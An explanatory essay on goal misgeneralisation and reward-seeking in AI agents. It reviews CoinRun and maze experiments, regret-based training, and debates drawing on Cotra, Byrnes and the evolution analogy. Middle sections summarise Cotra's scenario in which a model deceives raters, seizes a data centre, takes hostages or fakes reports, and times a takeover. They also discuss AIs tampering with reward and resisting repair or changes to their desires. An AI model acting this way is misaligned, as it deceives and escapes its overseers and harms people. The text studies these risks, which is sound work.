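In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and other obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. When they later moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the monsters competently.

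They also examined the agent's value estimate, using 950 images from different parts of the levels. The estimate was highest just before the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. But the wall wasn't exactly the agent's goal either. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though this took it past the point where its value estimate was highest. Nothing suggests that it was pursuing reward. After training, it would presumably have run past a lever that delivered reward just as it ran past the coin.

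In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and got a reward only for opening chests. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, much as a miser hoards money.

Designers can reduce such errors by training on cases where the correlate differs from the intended aim. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But a few such cases aren't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and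 colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in three maze games. In two of them, ordinary training failed until the correlate differed from the aim in about 10% of the levels, while in the third, 1% was enough.

Including a few levels where the cheese is elsewhere may not help. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99 levels out of 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 1 in each of those levels and 0 in the other, so it averages 0.99, while a mouse that goes to the cheese averages 1. If training stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible score, it could produce either mouse.

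Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried methods that choose training levels by regret:

regret = best possible reward in a level − reward the agent earned

The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 0 in the ordinary levels and 1 in the unusual one. A program that selects levels with high regret will keep choosing the unusual level until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. In the corner game, every such method tested worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. The methods failed in some other cases, and in the game with keys and chests one of them did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible reward was poor.

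These methods also rely on the reward being correct in the unusual cases, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. If it is wrong there, a method that corrects misgeneralisation could teach wireheading. Suppose one level let the mouse change its own score. A mouse that ignored this chance and fetched the cheese would have high regret, so the program would keep returning to that level until the mouse learned to tamper with its score.

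Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the agent in *CoinRun* without giving it any reward in the new levels. Their program used those levels to produce two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then chose between them by looking at pictures.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, sometimes jumping, without looking | 55.5% |
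| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues both guesses at once | 65.4% |
| Pursues the guess that the person chose | 71.7% |

The standard agent barely beat one that couldn't see the coin, so it was probably collecting coins mostly by accident. The improvement from asking a person is encouraging, but Armstrong and colleagues were testing their own company's proprietary method on one game. The person also had only two candidate goals to compare, and choosing among hundreds of things that might count as helping a customer would be much harder.

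### Goals that outlast their training

Companies train modern AI systems in several stages, so a mistaken goal from an early stage matters more if later training doesn't remove it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned to find one object, such as a red cross, and others learned to find one object and then a different one. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on, and recorded which object it reached first.

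The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as chess ratings do for players, and predicted choices by the formula:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

An object that scores one point higher than another should be chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should be chosen 88% of the time. Among pairs not used to set the scores, the agents chose the higher-scoring object more often than the other in 89.7% of pairs. Nothing in the training required this, since the agents had only ever had to find one object at a time.

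After the agents had learned to find the second object, they were still attracted to features of the first, even features the second didn't have. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about whatever was new in the second object. This resembles Steven Byrnes's "finders keepers", in which something that already predicts a reward keeps the credit for it. The order of the stages could therefore change what an agent ended up pursuing.

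It is hard to predict which correlate an agent will learn. Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Both teams used small networks in simple mazes. A language model trained on text about its designers' intentions might do better, or at least make different mistakes.

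### When an AI wants the reward

Developers may be able to manage an AI that wants reward, because they decide what it gets rewarded for. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) that this would last only as long as the developers stayed in control.

Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex, largely by having people rate its work on many kinds of tasks. The raters make mistakes, so Alex sometimes gets more reward by telling them what they want to hear. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, for example, Alex would probably have gotten more reward by hiding what it knew about the solar system. Alex also understands how its training works, so it learns to appear safe and honest while deceiving people when that increases its reward.

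Magma then puts a large number of copies of Alex to work on scientific research. They work so quickly that people can no longer follow the details and have to base rewards on general results, such as profits. At some point Alex can get more reward by taking control than by pleasing anyone. How it would do this depends on what exactly it has learned to want:

- If it wants a high number in Magma's records, it can seize the data centre, change the number and keep people out.
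- If it wants people to enter a high number, it can take them hostage.
- If it wants people to believe that it is doing well, it can show them false reports.

Magma couldn't prevent this by giving Alex the maximum reward every time, because a model can't learn from a reward that never changes. Punishing failed attempts might not help much either. Suppose Alex gets an average reward of 0.8 a day under human control, and would get 1 a day from then on if it took over. If failure would leave it with 0 a day, it should try once its chance of success is above 80%. If Magma would punish failure with −1 a day, the threshold rises to 90%, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Alex would still have a reason to take over, but it would wait longer. Cotra expects punishing early attempts to have this effect, and adds that a more patient Alex would give fewer warning signs.

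She thinks Alex would probably seek control even if it didn't care about reward. Training might leave it with a strange mixture of aims, and it could pursue most of them more freely if nobody could retrain it or switch it off. Alex might instead be kind, but she thinks Magma couldn't tell a kind model apart from the others. A kind model that was always honest would have lost reward during training, so one that stayed kind would have learned to deceive its raters too.

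Some people object that most humans with ambitious goals don't pursue them by theft or violence, so an AI might have similar scruples. Cotra replies that Alex's situation is different, because people who don't share its values control it almost completely. Humans in that position might rebel without being psychopaths. This is a fair reply if Alex has interests that human control frustrates, but a model whose main goal was to follow instructions would have little reason to rebel.

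Cotra's argument applies to some aims much better than to others. An AI has a reason to seize control only if more time, safety or resources would help it achieve its aim, and only if it plans far enough ahead to realise this. The CoinRun agent pursues something other than reward, but a data centre would not help it do so. Cotra assumes that the AI can make ambitious long-term plans and that the company developing it races ahead with only basic precautions. She calls the scenario simplified and unlikely to happen exactly as described, but thinks a takeover is more likely than not if her assumptions hold.

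### Would a wireheading AI just stop?

An AI that succeeded in wireheading might not be harmless. It would be if, having set its reward to the maximum, it had nothing left to do and became as inactive as Niven's current addict in his armchair. Its designers would then lose a useful system but have nothing to fear from it.

But somebody would notice that the AI had stopped working and try to repair it. A repair would end the high reward, so an AI that cares about future reward has a reason to prevent it. In Cotra's scenario, Alex defends the data centre against people who want to regain control of its reward. Ring and Orseau's idealised reward-seeker also ends up acting as if its only aim were to survive.

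The hopeful view may be right about an AI that doesn't look far ahead. *Scheming AIs* discusses models that care only about reward in the current episode (a single attempt at a task). If such a model could end the episode with a perfect score, it would have no reason to guard the score afterwards, though it might still do damage while getting it.

However, developers would soon retrain or replace an AI that did nothing. The wireheading AIs that remained in use would be those that kept working well enough to avoid suspicion, or those that nobody could stop. These might be harmful even if most wireheading AIs were not.

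### How long to go on correcting an AI's desires

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a dilemma for designers of an AI that learns as the brain does. If they keep adjusting the AI's desires to fit the reward, it will learn to exploit mistakes in the reward. For example, if people's feedback is part of the reward, the AI might kidnap their families to get better feedback. If the designers stop adjusting its desires, any mistakes in those desires will remain.

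The CoinRun agent illustrates both sides of the dilemma. If its training stops while the coin is always on the right, it will always run to the right. If training continues with coins in random places, it will learn to go to the coin, which is what the designers want. But if training then continues long enough in levels where the agent can also change its score, it will learn to do that instead. The designers need to stop after the agent has learned to go to the coin and before it learns to change its score, but they can't tell from the score when they have reached that point.

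People who avoid addictive drugs are stopping this process for themselves. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". An AI could do the same, or it might change its own learning rate directly, which a person couldn't do without brain surgery.

Whether an AI's refusal to wirehead would please its designers depends on what the AI already wanted. The same resistance that could protect good aims from corrupting experiences could also protect bad aims from correction. Byrnes expects AIs to resist changes to their desires by default, much as a man leading a disarmament project would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. But Byrnes doesn't think this is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they grow older.

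Stopping early also works only if the right desire forms first. Byrnes gives the example of teaching an AI not to mislead people. People get annoyed only when they notice they've been misled, so he expects the AI to learn not to get caught before it learns to be honest, which would leave no good moment to stop.

Byrnes is more worried about what happens when an AI with fixed desires meets something new. Suppose its designers have made it want "human flourishing", and it could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. Doing so would fit some parts of the idea of flourishing but not others. A person would think about the case and see how they felt. Byrnes fears that an AI without human social instincts would have no similar feelings to consult, and might settle on an answer that people found appalling.

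A commenter replies that models such as Claude Opus already reason well about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from human writing and later training. The commenter also doubts that innate instincts matter so much, since for most of history people lived alongside slaves without objecting. Byrnes thinks the models do well partly because the internet is full of science fiction, which already covers many cases that seem strange. The two could test this by inventing cases unlike anything in the training data, though the right answers would be hard to know.

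Human compassion may partly avoid the dilemma. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when those people are present, and stops revising what it has learned when they are absent. This would explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat their friends behind their backs, even though they would often get away with it. He offers no design that would give an AI the same protection.

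### Is human evolution a warning?

In one respect, a parent who refuses the experience machine for a child's sake is like the robot that loves cleaning fluid. Natural selection favoured reproductive fitness, and the parent pursues something correlated with it. If AI designers are in a similar position to natural selection, it would help to know how well pursuing such correlates has served fitness.

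In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat human evolution as a warning about AI, pointing to contraception and falling birth rates. Soares had earlier made a similar argument, that our ancestors couldn't reason about fitness, so they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When humans became able to reason about fitness, they invented condoms instead of adopting fitness as their aim.

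Jacob Cannell quotes that argument in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* and draws the opposite conclusion. He judges success by how many copies of human genes exist, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, he says, we would expect to find traces of earlier, extinct civilisations, perhaps built by dinosaurs. He adds that some people seem to aim at something like fitness, such as nobles who cared about their bloodlines.

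Commenters object that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whether or not the population grows. Suppose a species has 100 carriers of a gene and 100 non-carriers. The gene helps its carriers compete but harms the species, so the carriers leave 95 descendants and the others 85. The gene's share rises from 50% to 53%, while the population falls from 200 to 180. Cannell replies that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure, which is enough for his argument.

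Birth rates can support either side. One commenter notes that the world average was still 2.3 children per woman, above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population stable, and expects groups that have more children to replace those that have fewer. Another replies that people who are freest to choose their family size tend to choose small families. The second point seems more relevant to AI, since designers need to know what a system will do when it has more options than it had in training.

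Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that evolution differs too much from AI training to be good evidence about it. Natural selection acts on genes, which build a brain that then learns, whereas developers directly adjust the network that will do the work. People alive today also learned their values from the rewards they found in the modern world, rather than learning them on the savannah and carrying them into a world with contraceptives.

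If Pope is right, a couple who use contraception are more like a new agent trained in changed levels with an old reward than like the CoinRun agent, whose coin moved after training. Contraception would then be better evidence that a reward can become outdated than that learners misgeneralise, as Carl Shulman thinks humans do. Designers can update an outdated reward, but only if they notice that it no longer tracks what they want.

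In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight breaks fitness down into seven simpler goals and estimates how strongly people still pursue each one, compared with the distant past. The scores, out of 10, are admittedly made up.

| Goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Food, warmth and other physical needs | 9.5 |
| Safety | 9 |
| Friends and family | 6 |
| Status | 10 |
| Finding a partner | 8 |
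| Keeping a partner | 8 |
| Raising children | 7 |

The average is 8.2, so on this estimate people have kept most of the goals that used to promote fitness. But they have little interest in fitness itself. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm whenever he could. One Dutch donor did so and may have 1,000 children, but hardly anyone else wants to. dynomight thinks the evidence is both impressive, because people still go to great lengths to have children, and alarming, because they ignore by far the most effective way of doing so.

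One of dynomight's readers points out that people accept only some substitutes. Most would eat sweets without calories, and many take a pill to have sex without having children, but they would be horrified by a pill that gave them the feelings of parenthood without a child. The reader suspects that humans have evolved a general resistance to cheating on the things that matter most, and finds this hopeful for AI. But this resistance protects people's own aims. A parent who turns down the pill does so because they care about the child, and a robot that left its meter alone could likewise care about its cleaning fluid rather than what its designers wanted.

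Culture may also keep birth rates higher than they would otherwise be, since many parents raise their children to want children. dynomight worries that AI systems that talked to one another would develop a culture too. The messages that spread most widely would be the ones that encouraged AIs to copy themselves and pass the message on, whatever their designers had trained them to want.
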